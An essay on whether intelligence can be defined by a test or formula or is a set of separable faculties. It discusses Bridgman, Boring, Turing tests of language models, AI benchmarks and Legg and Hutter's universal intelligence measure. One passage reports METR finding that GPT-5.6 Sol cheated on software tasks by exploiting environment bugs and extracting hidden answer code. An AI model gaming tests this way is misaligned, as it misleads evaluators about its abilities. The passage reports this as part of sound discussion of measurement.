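# Operational Definitions of Intelligence and the Idea That Intelligence Is a Collection of Separable Faculties

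## The two questions and the terms they use

People call a person, an animal or a machine intelligent when it is good at solving problems, learning and coping with the unfamiliar. Psychologists have tested for intelligence for over a century, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now test their own systems for it, but neither field has a definition that all its members accept. Some researchers want to settle the matter with an operational definition, which defines a concept by a procedure for measuring or detecting it. Others reply that intelligence is a collection of faculties, meaning distinct mental abilities such as memory and reasoning, so there is no single thing to measure. On this view, a person or a machine may have one faculty and lack another.

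In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They scored GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, on ten abilities worth ten points each. GPT-5 received all ten points for mathematics, including calculus, and none for long-term memory storage, where a typical task is to recall an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day.

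The gap comes from how engineers make such models. A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each artificial neuron influences the next. Developers adjust the weights before release, and conversations with users don't change them. According to Transformer's article *Teaching AI to learn*, adjusting them later is risky because new training tends to overwrite old knowledge.

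Developers have since given newer models software that keeps written notes between sessions, with mixed results. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights attempted 97 tasks four times each. It improved on later attempts only when it had a memory, because the software stored a verified rule after a failure and retrieved it the next time. In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) gave models abstract puzzles whose rules came back after long gaps with new examples. Stored notes generally did not help unless experts had told the model how to use them. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reports that even GPT-6 Astra, a much later and stronger OpenAI model, lost part of what it had learned when only a note was passed on. It lost almost nothing in the simulated worlds it had worked out quickly and more in those that had taken it longer.

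Whether a system like GPT-5 is intelligent, and how intelligent it is, depends on two questions. The first is whether a measurement or a formula can define intelligence. If one could, two people who disagreed about GPT-5 could settle the disagreement by running the procedure, and they could compare very different things on one scale. The engineer James Albus wanted a definition that would cover everything from an insect to Einstein and from a thermostat to the most sophisticated computer. Some also hope that engineers could use the formula as a target and build a general system directly. The second question is whether intelligence is one thing. If mathematical skill and memory are simply different abilities, there may be no single answer to how intelligent a system is, just as there may be none to how healthy an athlete with a broken wrist is.

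### What a definition can do

Whether a definition is good depends on its purpose. In two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), a lexicographer defining "cool" wants accuracy, while a mathematician defining "group" wants a fruitful concept. A descriptive definition reports how people already use a word, so a counterexample counts against it. A stipulative definition assigns a meaning that need not match earlier use. If someone stipulates that a "raimex" is a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, nobody can object that raimexes are really something else.

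The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for a definition that falls between these. It keeps the uses of a word that matter for some purpose and settles the rest by decision. Most serious proposals about intelligence are explications. They are meant to keep the ordinary word's central cases and can give up some of the others, so the fair objection to them is that they keep the wrong ones.

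Swartz (1997), in *Definitions, Dictionaries, and Meanings*, lists operational definitions as a separate kind, alongside stipulative and lexical ones. Operational definitions are distinctive in naming a procedure. The psychologist Edwin Boring gave a blunt example in 1923, when he wrote that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. A few years later, the physicist Percy Bridgman turned the general idea into a doctrine about all scientific concepts. An operational definition can be offered as a stipulation or as a claim about what a word already means. Someone who says "by intelligence I shall mean the score on this test" is stipulating, so the definition can't be false, but it also can't show that a high scorer is intelligent in anyone else's sense. Saying that the score captures what people meant all along is a claim that needs evidence. Arguments about machine intelligence often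 move from the stipulation to the claim without acknowledging the change.

A definition of intelligence may not be necessary at all. *What is Intelligence?*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, uses the self-driving car to suggest that a definition can wait. In 1995 a car called Navlab crossed the United States and steered itself for 98.2% of the trip. Nobody had a definition that settled whether it was self-driving, but the engineers did not need one because they could measure accidents, speeds and the share of the journey completed without human help. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because everyone roughly agreed on what a finished self-driving car would do, while people who argue about intelligence disagree about what an intelligent system would do.

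### How far usage varies

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered some 70 informal definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. GPT-5 meets some of these definitions but not others. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, called intelligence the ability to solve hard problems, which GPT-5 clearly has. The AI researcher Roger Schank defined it as getting better over time, which GPT-5 doesn't do until its developers train it again, because its weights are frozen. V. A. C. Henmon, a psychologist of the 1920s, required both the capacity for knowledge and the knowledge possessed. GPT-5 possesses plenty of knowledge but has little capacity to acquire more once released.

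Definitions in the collection also contradict each other on whether intelligence is one thing. Arthur Jensen described it as a general factor that runs through every type of performance, and Cyril Burt as a capacity that enters into everything a child says or does. Anne Anastasi denied that it was a single ability and called it a composite of the several functions that a particular culture requires for survival and advancement. The 2006 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* likewise did not define it as a single ability. Hans Eysenck used the word for the brain's biology, behaviour in daily life and performance on tests, and labelled these A, B and C to distinguish them.

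Legg and Hutter argued that many of the definitions amount to the same thing in different words. They picked out three recurring features: an individual agent interacts with an environment, it succeeds or fails at some goal, and it adapts to different goals and environments. They condensed these into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They had already turned this idea into a formula by the time they published the list of definitions, so their reading of it was not neutral. Still, the common core is real, since most of the AI researchers' definitions and many of the psychologists' mention goals, problems or adaptation.

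Legg and Hutter's definition does not settle whether Jensen or Anastasi is right, because an agent could achieve goals in many environments with either one powerful general ability or thirty unrelated ones. It does not quite settle the case of GPT-5 either. An agent that learns will succeed in more environments, which is why Legg and Hutter regard learning as implicit in their definition, but an agent given enough knowledge in advance might succeed in a great many environments without learning anything further.

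### Constructs, faculties and benchmarks

Testers can't observe reasoning ability or memory capacity directly, so they infer these abilities from people's answers. Psychologists call a property inferred this way a construct, and a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct it is said to measure. In this report, a faculty is a construct that is also claimed to be a distinct part of intelligence. AI researchers mostly work with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which they use to compare systems. Concluding from a benchmark score that a system reasons well requires a further argument.

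That step easily goes wrong with memory. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure whether AI systems improve with experience. In *Continual Learning Bench*, they complained that existing tests mostly check related abilities, such as recalling a fact from an earlier conversation. In one of their tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose names and formats are deliberately obscure. It may send up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns a higher reward for using fewer. An agent that learns the database's conventions early should need fewer queries later.

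Even here the raw score misleads, because a strong model may do well from the start and learn nothing. So Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every question, and took the difference as the measure of learning:

gain = score with experience − score without it

Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved the highest gain when it kept the whole history in context, making 25.4% of the possible improvement on average across six kinds of task. The same model made 18.2% when it had to maintain its own notepad. A tester measuring how well "Claude Sonnet 4.6" learns therefore has to specify whether the test is of the model alone or the model with its notes.

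### Two senses of "general"

"General intelligence" has two meanings, which are easy to confuse because the properties they describe often occur together. In AI the phrase usually refers to breadth, the range of tasks a system can do. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use it to describe correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. If people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, a single statistical variable can summarise much of the difference in their scores. Psychologists call that variable the general factor, or *g*, and disagree about whether anything in the mind corresponds to it.

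Four imaginary systems are enough to separate the two meanings. Their scores are out of 100.

| System | Translation | Programming | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| C | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| D | 70 | 70 | 90 |

All four systems do every task, and none scores below 70, so by the standard of breadth they are all fairly general. The average score is 80 in both translation and programming. Multiplying each system's distance from the average in translation by its distance in programming gives 10 × 10 = 100 for A, 10 × (−10) = −100 for B, −100 for C and 100 for D. These products add up to zero, so the correlation between translation and programming is zero. The correlations for the other two pairs of tasks are also zero. How well a system translates doesn't help predict how well it programs or plans, and there is no general factor in the table.

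The opposite case is just as easy to construct. Four pocket calculators that can only add, subtract and multiply might score 20, 40, 60 and 80, with each calculator getting the same score on all three operations. Scores on the three operations would then be perfectly correlated, and one number would summarize each calculator's results, even though the calculators have a narrow range of abilities.

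Correlations are also computed across a group, so a single system has scores but no correlations. In the psychologists' sense, "GPT-5 has general intelligence" can therefore mean only that GPT-5 scores high on a factor computed from many systems. If every system in the table gained five points on every task, all of them would be more capable, but the correlations would stay the same.

Real data contain something close to the imaginary case. Krakauer compared published benchmark scores and found a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, which tests the writing of short computer programs, and MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions on academic subjects. Many models do reasonably well on both. However, the figure rests on few models and is an exception. Across eight benchmarks for which he had better data, the average correlation was 0.82.

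### Why the two questions are linked

Ranking the four systems requires combining the columns. System A comes first on any sensible scheme, but the order of B, C and D depends entirely on the weights. B is second if translation counts most, C is second if programming does, and B, C and D tie if all three abilities count equally. By contrast, any positive weights put the calculators in the same order. This is why it matters, when defining intelligence, whether it is one thing. If abilities rise and fall together, a single measure can be nearly right even if its components are chosen carelessly. Otherwise, whoever writes the definition must make a choice that the data don't determine, either picking one ability and calling it intelligence or fixing weights among several.

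GPT-5's score depends on which abilities are counted and how they are weighted. It scores 100% on mathematics and 0% on long-term storage. Hendrycks and colleagues weight all ten abilities equally, which gives it a total of 57%. If storage had half the total weight and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, the total would be about 32%. Hendrycks and colleagues say their weights are one of many reasonable choices, and they advise readers to look at the separate scores as well as the total.

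Counting faculties in turn requires tests, and the choice of tests affects the count. Lenton and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, a store that replayed demonstrations it had already paid to see. The store reduced what the model spent on hints and wrong answers by 37% on puzzles whose rules it had met before, but had no measurable effect on puzzles with new rules. When they instead trained the model's weights to imitate a stronger model, spending fell by 57% on puzzles with familiar rules and 29% on those with new rules. If they had tested only familiar rules, the two methods would have looked like weaker and stronger versions of a single ability to learn. The results on new rules suggest two abilities, remembering a task and getting better at tasks of that kind, and only the trained model had gained the second.

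## Defining intelligence by a test

Boring defined intelligence in 1923 as what the tests measure, and Bridgman extended the approach to every scientific concept. Both claimed less than their best-known sentences suggest.

### Bridgman and Boring

Bridgman's concern with measurement came partly from his own laboratory. He produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and because existing gauges failed, he had to devise new ways to measure them. He also learned from Einstein's work on simultaneity. Physicists had assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not, without saying how anyone would check. Einstein specified a method using light signals, and it followed that observers moving at different speeds could disagree about which events were simultaneous.

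Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, concluded that physicists should define a concept by what they do to measure it. On this view, the length of a house is the number of times a measuring rod fits along it when someone lays it down in a specified way. Newton's absolute time is meaningless because every operation for measuring time is relative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) quotes his general rule: "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations."

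Bridgman later softened his rule. In 1938 he admitted that it went too far when people took it out of context. He also accepted concepts that no instrument measures directly, such as the stress inside a solid body, as long as the theory connected to measurement somewhere. By then psychologists had turned his remarks into a doctrine called operationism, and in 1953 he told a symposium that he had created a Frankenstein.

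In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, Boring noted that people who repeat an intelligence test can't change their scores much, and that a second test puts them in roughly the same order as the first. The tests were evidently measuring something stable, which he proposed to call intelligence until further research allowed a wider definition. He admitted that his definition was narrow and wished psychologists had picked a technical term, since the ordinary word covers much more.

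The definition was partly a way to limit what testers could claim. Army psychologists had reported that the average American had a mental age of about fourteen, which alarmed the public. Boring replied that the figure applied only to what the tests tested, and that skill and knowledge presumably keep growing throughout adult life. Some competent army surgeons had scored low. He compared tested intelligence to power and special abilities to the machines that use it, and he thought it foolish to bet on the power and ignore the machine. He left open whether people inherit intelligence.

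Researchers were giving animals mazes and puzzle boxes, but Boring refused to count these as tests of intelligence unless they correlated with intelligence. He therefore already had a standard for admitting new tests, which could not have come from defining intelligence as "what the tests test."

A few months earlier, the journalist Walter Lippmann had questioned whether the tests measured anything in the way a ruler does. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922), he pointed out that people know how to isolate length, whether in soldiers, bricks or chlorine molecules. Nobody had isolated intelligence like that. His complaint matters more now that researchers want to measure people and machines on one scale.

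### Turing's game and the tests that followed

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing asked whether machines can think. He thought that looking for the answer in the ordinary meaning of "think" would reduce the question to an opinion poll, so he replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, and then a machine takes the man's place. In the version that became standard, a judge converses with a person and a machine and has to pick out the person.

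Turing's imitation game is weaker than a definition in Bridgman's sense. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) describes it as a possible way to detect an intelligent agent, which Turing proposed without defining intelligence. He granted that a machine might think so differently from humans that it would lose, so failure proves little. Success was supposed to count for more, because we also rely only on behaviour when we decide that other people think.

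Researchers interested in general AI later suggested harder tests. MIRI's 2013 post *What is AGI?* lists four possible operational definitions, apparently in order of difficulty. The first is meeting the conditions for the $100,000 Loebner Prize, roughly a Turing test in which a program must fool half the judges over 30 minutes and also interpret sound and images. In the coffee test, a robot must enter an ordinary American house and work out how to make coffee, including finding the machine and understanding its buttons. In the robot college student test, a robot must enrol at a university, take the same classes as everyone else and earn a degree.

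The last is the AI researcher Nils Nilsson's employment test, which a system passes if it could fully automate economically important jobs. A tester might list jobs and set a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence. MIRI's post favoured this test but expressed doubt that any single human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs.

The tests require different abilities, although ranking them by difficulty suggests that they are stages of a single progression. A system that only reads and writes might earn top marks for every essay in a degree course and still be unable to pick up a coffee pot. If faculties are separable, systems could pass the tests in almost any order, and the coffee test and the employment test, used as definitions of general intelligence, define different things.

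### When the procedure changes

Bridgman saw that his view implies a separate concept for each method of measurement. A surveyor can measure a house by laying a rod along it. Astronomers can't measure the distance to the moon that way, so they infer it from the time light takes to travel there and back. To Bridgman these were two concepts of length, which strictly needed two names. He let physicists use a single name as a practical convenience, provided both methods gave the same number wherever both could be applied.

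METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran into the same difficulty in June 2026. It reports a model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes people two hours, however quickly the model itself works.

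METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

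| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model and its attempts are the same. The middle figure is so uncertain because METR had no data for several informative long tasks after it discarded the attempts in which the model cheated. Long tasks were already scarce, as only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

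A strict operationist could reply that nothing has gone wrong, because METR has measured three different things: how long a task the model can complete within the rules, how long a task it can complete by any means, and how well it does on the attempts where it doesn't cheat. For a model that never cheated, all three would give the same number, just as a rod and a light beam give the same length for a field. GPT-5.6 Sol falls outside the range in which the methods agree. METR could define "time horizon" as the first measure and publish 11.3 hours. It would also have to standardize the prompts and task wording, since it believes both affect how much a model cheats.

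METR said that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It then used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI to judge that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing systems on software and research tasks. That reasoning makes sense only if the model has a capability that the procedure might measure incorrectly. If the procedure defined the capability, METR could have been unsure only about chance variation between runs.

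The philosopher Carl Hempel objected more generally that a separate concept for every procedure would give science an endless number of concepts of length and temperature, when it aims for a simple and unified account of the world. Getting the same number from two procedures is not enough to show that they measure the same thing. *Operationism again*, a critique of Bridgman's defenders, gives the example of a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly that both read 37. To treat two procedures as measures of one thing, a scientist needs a reason to expect them to agree.

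### A machine that looks up its answers

Something unintelligent might pass even a single, fully specified test. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers have listed every possible conversation, up to an hour long, in which one side always replies sensibly. When the judge types a message, the machine finds a listed conversation that opens with it and sends the next line. When the judge answers, it finds a conversation that begins with all three messages so far and sends the fourth. The machine would pass a Turing test of up to an hour by searching a list. Block argued that all the intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

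Nobody could build this machine. Suppose that the judge writes messages of ten words and has only ten plausible choices for each word, which makes 10¹⁰ possible messages. By the judge's eighth message, the number of different sequences for which the machine needs a stored reply is:

(10¹⁰)⁸ = 10⁸⁰

That is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber used the limits on storage to defend the Turing test in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). Any machine small enough to exist would have to produce its replies from something far more compact than a list, so it would have to handle conversations nobody had written down for it.

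Block had anticipated the point about size and thought it irrelevant, because he was discussing what intelligence is and needed only a conceivable machine. He is right if the definition claims to give the whole meaning of the word. Someone offering an explication can accept misjudging a machine that will never exist. But replying that the machine is infeasible adds a premise about its size to the result of the test, so the judge relies on a fact about how the machine works as well as on what it types.

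The reply also applies only to open-ended tests. A machine could pass a benchmark of 500 fixed questions with a 500-row table, which would fit easily on a phone. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes how models can achieve unrealistic scores by memorising benchmark data from their training. In some studies, changing only the names in arithmetic problems shifted the results drastically. These models are much more capable than Block's machine, but they may answer memorised questions as it does, by looking up stored answers.

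John Searle's 1980 objection went further. He imagined a man who follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and produces convincing answers without understanding any Chinese. Searle concluded that no behavioural success could establish understanding. His objection applies however compact the rules are, so the storage argument does not answer it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such disputes are less hypothetical now that language models pass the Turing test and many other behavioural tests.

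### What happened when machines passed

In March 2025, the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published *Large language models pass the Turing test*. Each judge in their experiment conversed for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then decided which was the person. A judge guessing at random would choose the AI system half the time. When Jones and Bergen told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges chose it as the human in 73% of games. With the same prompt, Meta's LLaMa-3.1 reached 56%, which was not significantly different from chance. Judges chose GPT-4o in 21% of games and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%.

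The procedure matters here too. In an earlier experiment, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, each judge spoke to one partner and said whether it was human. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time, so whether GPT-4 passed depended on whether it was compared with chance (50%) or with people. The three-party format removes this ambiguity by making the judge choose between a person and a machine.

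Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Judges identified GPT-4.5 correctly only 27% of the time, far below that limit. ELIZA did not fall far short of fooling the 30% of judges implied by Turing's forecast, which suggests that this was always a low standard.

Few people concluded that the question of machine intelligence was settled. Live Science's *GPT-4.5 is the first AI model to pass an authentic Turing test* reported the result as a milestone, while BGR's *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* called the test "somewhat antiquated" and the conditions very specific. In the peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) reported that three systems had reached at least 50% and said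 this raised questions about how well the test measures intelligence.

People once treated chess as a sign of general intelligence. MIRI's post quotes Allen Newell and his colleagues, who wrote in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavour. Computers later beat the best human players without becoming good at much else, and people stopped seeing chess this way.

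Defenders of the Turing test may reasonably suspect that critics change the standard whenever a machine meets it. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) asks who would have claimed, before machines mastered language, that learning and using it required no intelligence. Critics who conclude only afterwards that conversation is easy should explain why they changed their minds. Newell and his colleagues, by contrast, stated their doubt in advance, allowing that a machine might play excellent chess by a trick that revealed nothing about human thought.

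Some recent evidence about what passing the Turing test involves supports the critics. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish with GPT-5.2. They expected Finnish judges to catch the model, but of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With only 36 games, the test could have missed a moderate ability to spot the machine. The judges' reasons are more informative. The model wrote convincing slang, which the judges didn't expect. In 23 exchanges a judge treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and only 2 of those judgements were correct.

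GPT-4.5's 73% may have a similar explanation. If its messages had been indistinguishable from a person's, judges would have chosen it about half the time. They chose it far more often, so they must have noticed some difference and misread it. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tested this possibility with written answers to short stories. People were poor at telling GPT-5's answers from human ones. On a scale where 0 is guessing, they scored 0.77 when they had to find the AI's answer and 0.27 when they had to find the human's, while GPT-5 as a judge scored about 2 on both tasks. A simple statistical model that used features such as punctuation and typing errors was right 92.5% of the time, so the text contained information that people failed to use. An operational definition that relies on a human judge therefore partly measures the judge, and a machine that fails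 could pass with a different judge.

The systems also had to hide some of what they could do. In the Finnish test, GPT-5.2 played a persona it had written for itself, with instructions to forget details, hesitate and not try to seem intelligent. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, argues that Turing's test was always about normal intelligence, mistakes included, and that language models are unlikely to pass because their developers aim for exceptional performance. The persona prompts show that a model can imitate ordinary limitations when told to. But they also confirm that passing depends on resembling people, so a machine could fail by solving problems too hard for any person.

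### Tests as evidence

Someone who accepts that GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test can still deny that it is intelligent. They may be mistaken, but they aren't contradicting themselves, as they would be if they denied that a bachelor is unmarried. They must therefore mean something by "intelligent" other than passing the test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, explains how a test can be useful without defining the quality it measures. It deals with constructs, qualities for which psychologists accept no single measure as a complete definition. A construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it with other constructs and with things people can observe, including test results.

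The psychologist Edward Tolman, for example, measured hunger in rats by the time since their last feeding, without denying that hunger was also a feeling. If the hours do indicate hunger, they should predict other things, such as how much a rat eats and how hard it works for food. When such predictions succeed, psychologists have more reason to trust the measure. Cronbach and Meehl listed three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was flawed. Deciding between them takes further research. Strict operationism rules out the first explanation from the start, because a procedure that defines a concept can't fail to measure it.

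The same reasoning applies to AI. Kearns says people want to know whether a model can do mathematics well enough to file their taxes or teach their children, and do not really care how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark. METR applied this reasoning when it checked its three estimates against other benchmarks. A Turing test result would need similar support. If conversational success indicates intelligence, systems that pass should also do better at other tasks that require intelligence, such as learning an unfamiliar job.

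Psychologists developed their network by studying people, however, and its connections may not hold for machines. A person who has mastered calculus can almost certainly remember an address from that morning, so an employer can infer something about memory from a calculus exam that doesn't test it. GPT-5, by contrast, got full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage. Researchers who give a human test to a machine have to establish again what else a good score predicts, which is why some now audit the validity of AI benchmarks.

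## Defining intelligence by a formula

A formula that refers only to computation would not depend on facts about people and could in principle cover any system. Legg and Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), based on their definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula measures how much an agent achieves. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a rival that measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

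### Legg and Hutter's measure

The definition fits on one line:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which may be a program or a person pressing buttons, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. Each μ is an environment, meaning a situation that responds to what the agent does. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K(μ) is the environment's complexity. The symbol Σ_μ means to add up the results over every environment that a computer could simulate.

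An agent and its environment take turns, with the environment sending an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responding with an action. In Legg and Hutter's example, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed 50-cent coins will show, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the tosses. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that notices can earn more by changing its guess. The rewards define the goal, so a tester can give an agent a new goal without explaining it in words.

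When rewards are added up, which of two agents scores higher can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds it trails by 900 to 936. Legg and Hutter did not want a separate setting for how much future rewards count, so they admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The relative weight of early and late rewards is then part of each environment's definition, and V always lies between 0 and 1.

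K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A trillion coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list of results will reproduce them. The length of a program depends on its language, so the definition needs a fixed language. Formally, this is a reference machine, a universal Turing machine that can run any program. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a complexity of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8.

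Legg and Hutter could not give infinitely many environments equal weight, and they favoured simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth value is 58. On intelligence tests the correct answer is 10, and Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to reward the same preference on average. They weighted environments by complexity, not difficulty. A complex environment is still easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

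Under this measure Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has very little intelligence, because it does extremely well in one environment with a small weight and badly in almost all others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, because that program can exploit some of the structure in a great many environments.

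### Why the reference machine matters

In a hypothetical case with only three environments, A, B and C, a specialist earns the full reward of 1 in A and nothing in B or C, while a generalist earns 0.5 in each. The table shows their universal intelligence for two sets of complexities.

| Complexity of A, B, C | Weight of A, B, C | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 bits | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
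| 3, 2, 1 bits | 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.4375 |

The specialist wins in the first row and loses badly in the second, although neither agent has changed. Changing the reference machine can have this effect. Legg and Veness point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments that lists can describe compactly, while one resembling Prolog, a logic-based language, would favour environments with logical rules.

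More extreme cases are easy to construct. Any reference machine can be modified to run chess if a program's first bit is 0, and otherwise to run the rest of the program as before. On the modified machine, chess has a complexity of 1 bit and a weight of one half, and every other environment is just 1 bit more complex than before. If Deep Blue earns nearly the full reward at chess, it scores nearly 0.5 from chess alone. An agent that earns nothing at chess can't score more than 0.5, even if it is perfect at everything else.

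Mathematicians usually tolerate the choice of machine because an invariance theorem guarantees that switching machines changes any complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits. This guarantee is reassuring for a string with a complexity of a million bits, but it helps much less here. The formula turns bits into powers of two, so a difference of 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about 1,000.

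Hutter himself later showed, with Leike, how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine (*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, 2015). AIXI is a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score on a given reference machine. Leike and Hutter constructed an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. Another reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. On that machine, this same AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

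Leike and Hutter also proved that any agent a computer can run scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. They used an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a chosen policy, but gives no further reward once it deviates. If that environment has enough weight, following the policy is nearly optimal, even if the policy is to do nothing. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

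*Universal Intelligence* concedes that the ranking of agents can depend on the machine, but says that switching between simple machines should make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, and a tester would presumably avoid them, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. A tester could accept only machines that some standard machine can imitate with a short program, but would then have to choose the standard machine. Hibbard (2011), in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, also proved that the measure is biased unless the choice of machine is constrained.

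The formula therefore defines a family of measures, one for each reference machine. Choosing a machine sets the weight of chess and every other task, just as a benchmark's designer decides how much translation counts relative to programming. The choice is less visible when it is made by picking a programming language.

### No ranking without weights

A tester cannot avoid the choice by treating all environments alike, because the no-free-lunch theorems show that all agents then perform equally well on average. Suppose that an agent sees two binary digits and has to predict a third. There are eight possible sequences, and if they are equally likely, every opening pair is followed by 0 as often as by 1. A program that predicts that the second digit will repeat is therefore right in four of the eight cases, as is a program that predicts that it will change or one that always answers 1.

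The same thing happens with larger problems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves a version of this result for programs that learn to classify things from examples. If all ways of labelling the things are equally likely, every program has the same expected error, which is one half when there are two labels. Under this assumption, past examples don't help predict new ones, so after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one.

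Some critics concluded that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter correctly replied that the theorems do not apply to their measure, which doesn't weight environments equally. In the three-digit example, suppose that 000 and 111 together have half the weight and the other six sequences share the rest. The program that expects repetition is then right two-thirds of the time, and the one that expects change only one-third. But this ranking depends on the weights. All the programs tie when the weights are equal, and extra weight on alternating sequences would reverse the order. Hibbard proved a no-free-lunch result for a finite version of Legg and Hutter's measure.

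The best argument for favouring simple environments is that the real world contains a lot of structure. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share much of their structure and that neural networks suit such problems well. This is a good reason to reject equal weights, but a weaker reason to halve an environment's weight for each additional bit in its description on one particular machine.

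*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the measure. Occam's razor is a rule about which explanation to believe, so a tester cannot use it to decide which successes to count. Someone could follow the rule and still care more about whether a machine can nurse a patient than whether it can continue a short sequence.

Adding the results together also requires a substantial assumption. As *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out, weighting them presupposes that performance in very different environments can be compared and combined into a single number. Anyone who thinks intelligence is a collection of faculties will object that the formula gives every agent one score, even an agent whose abilities are unrelated.

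### From the formula to a usable test

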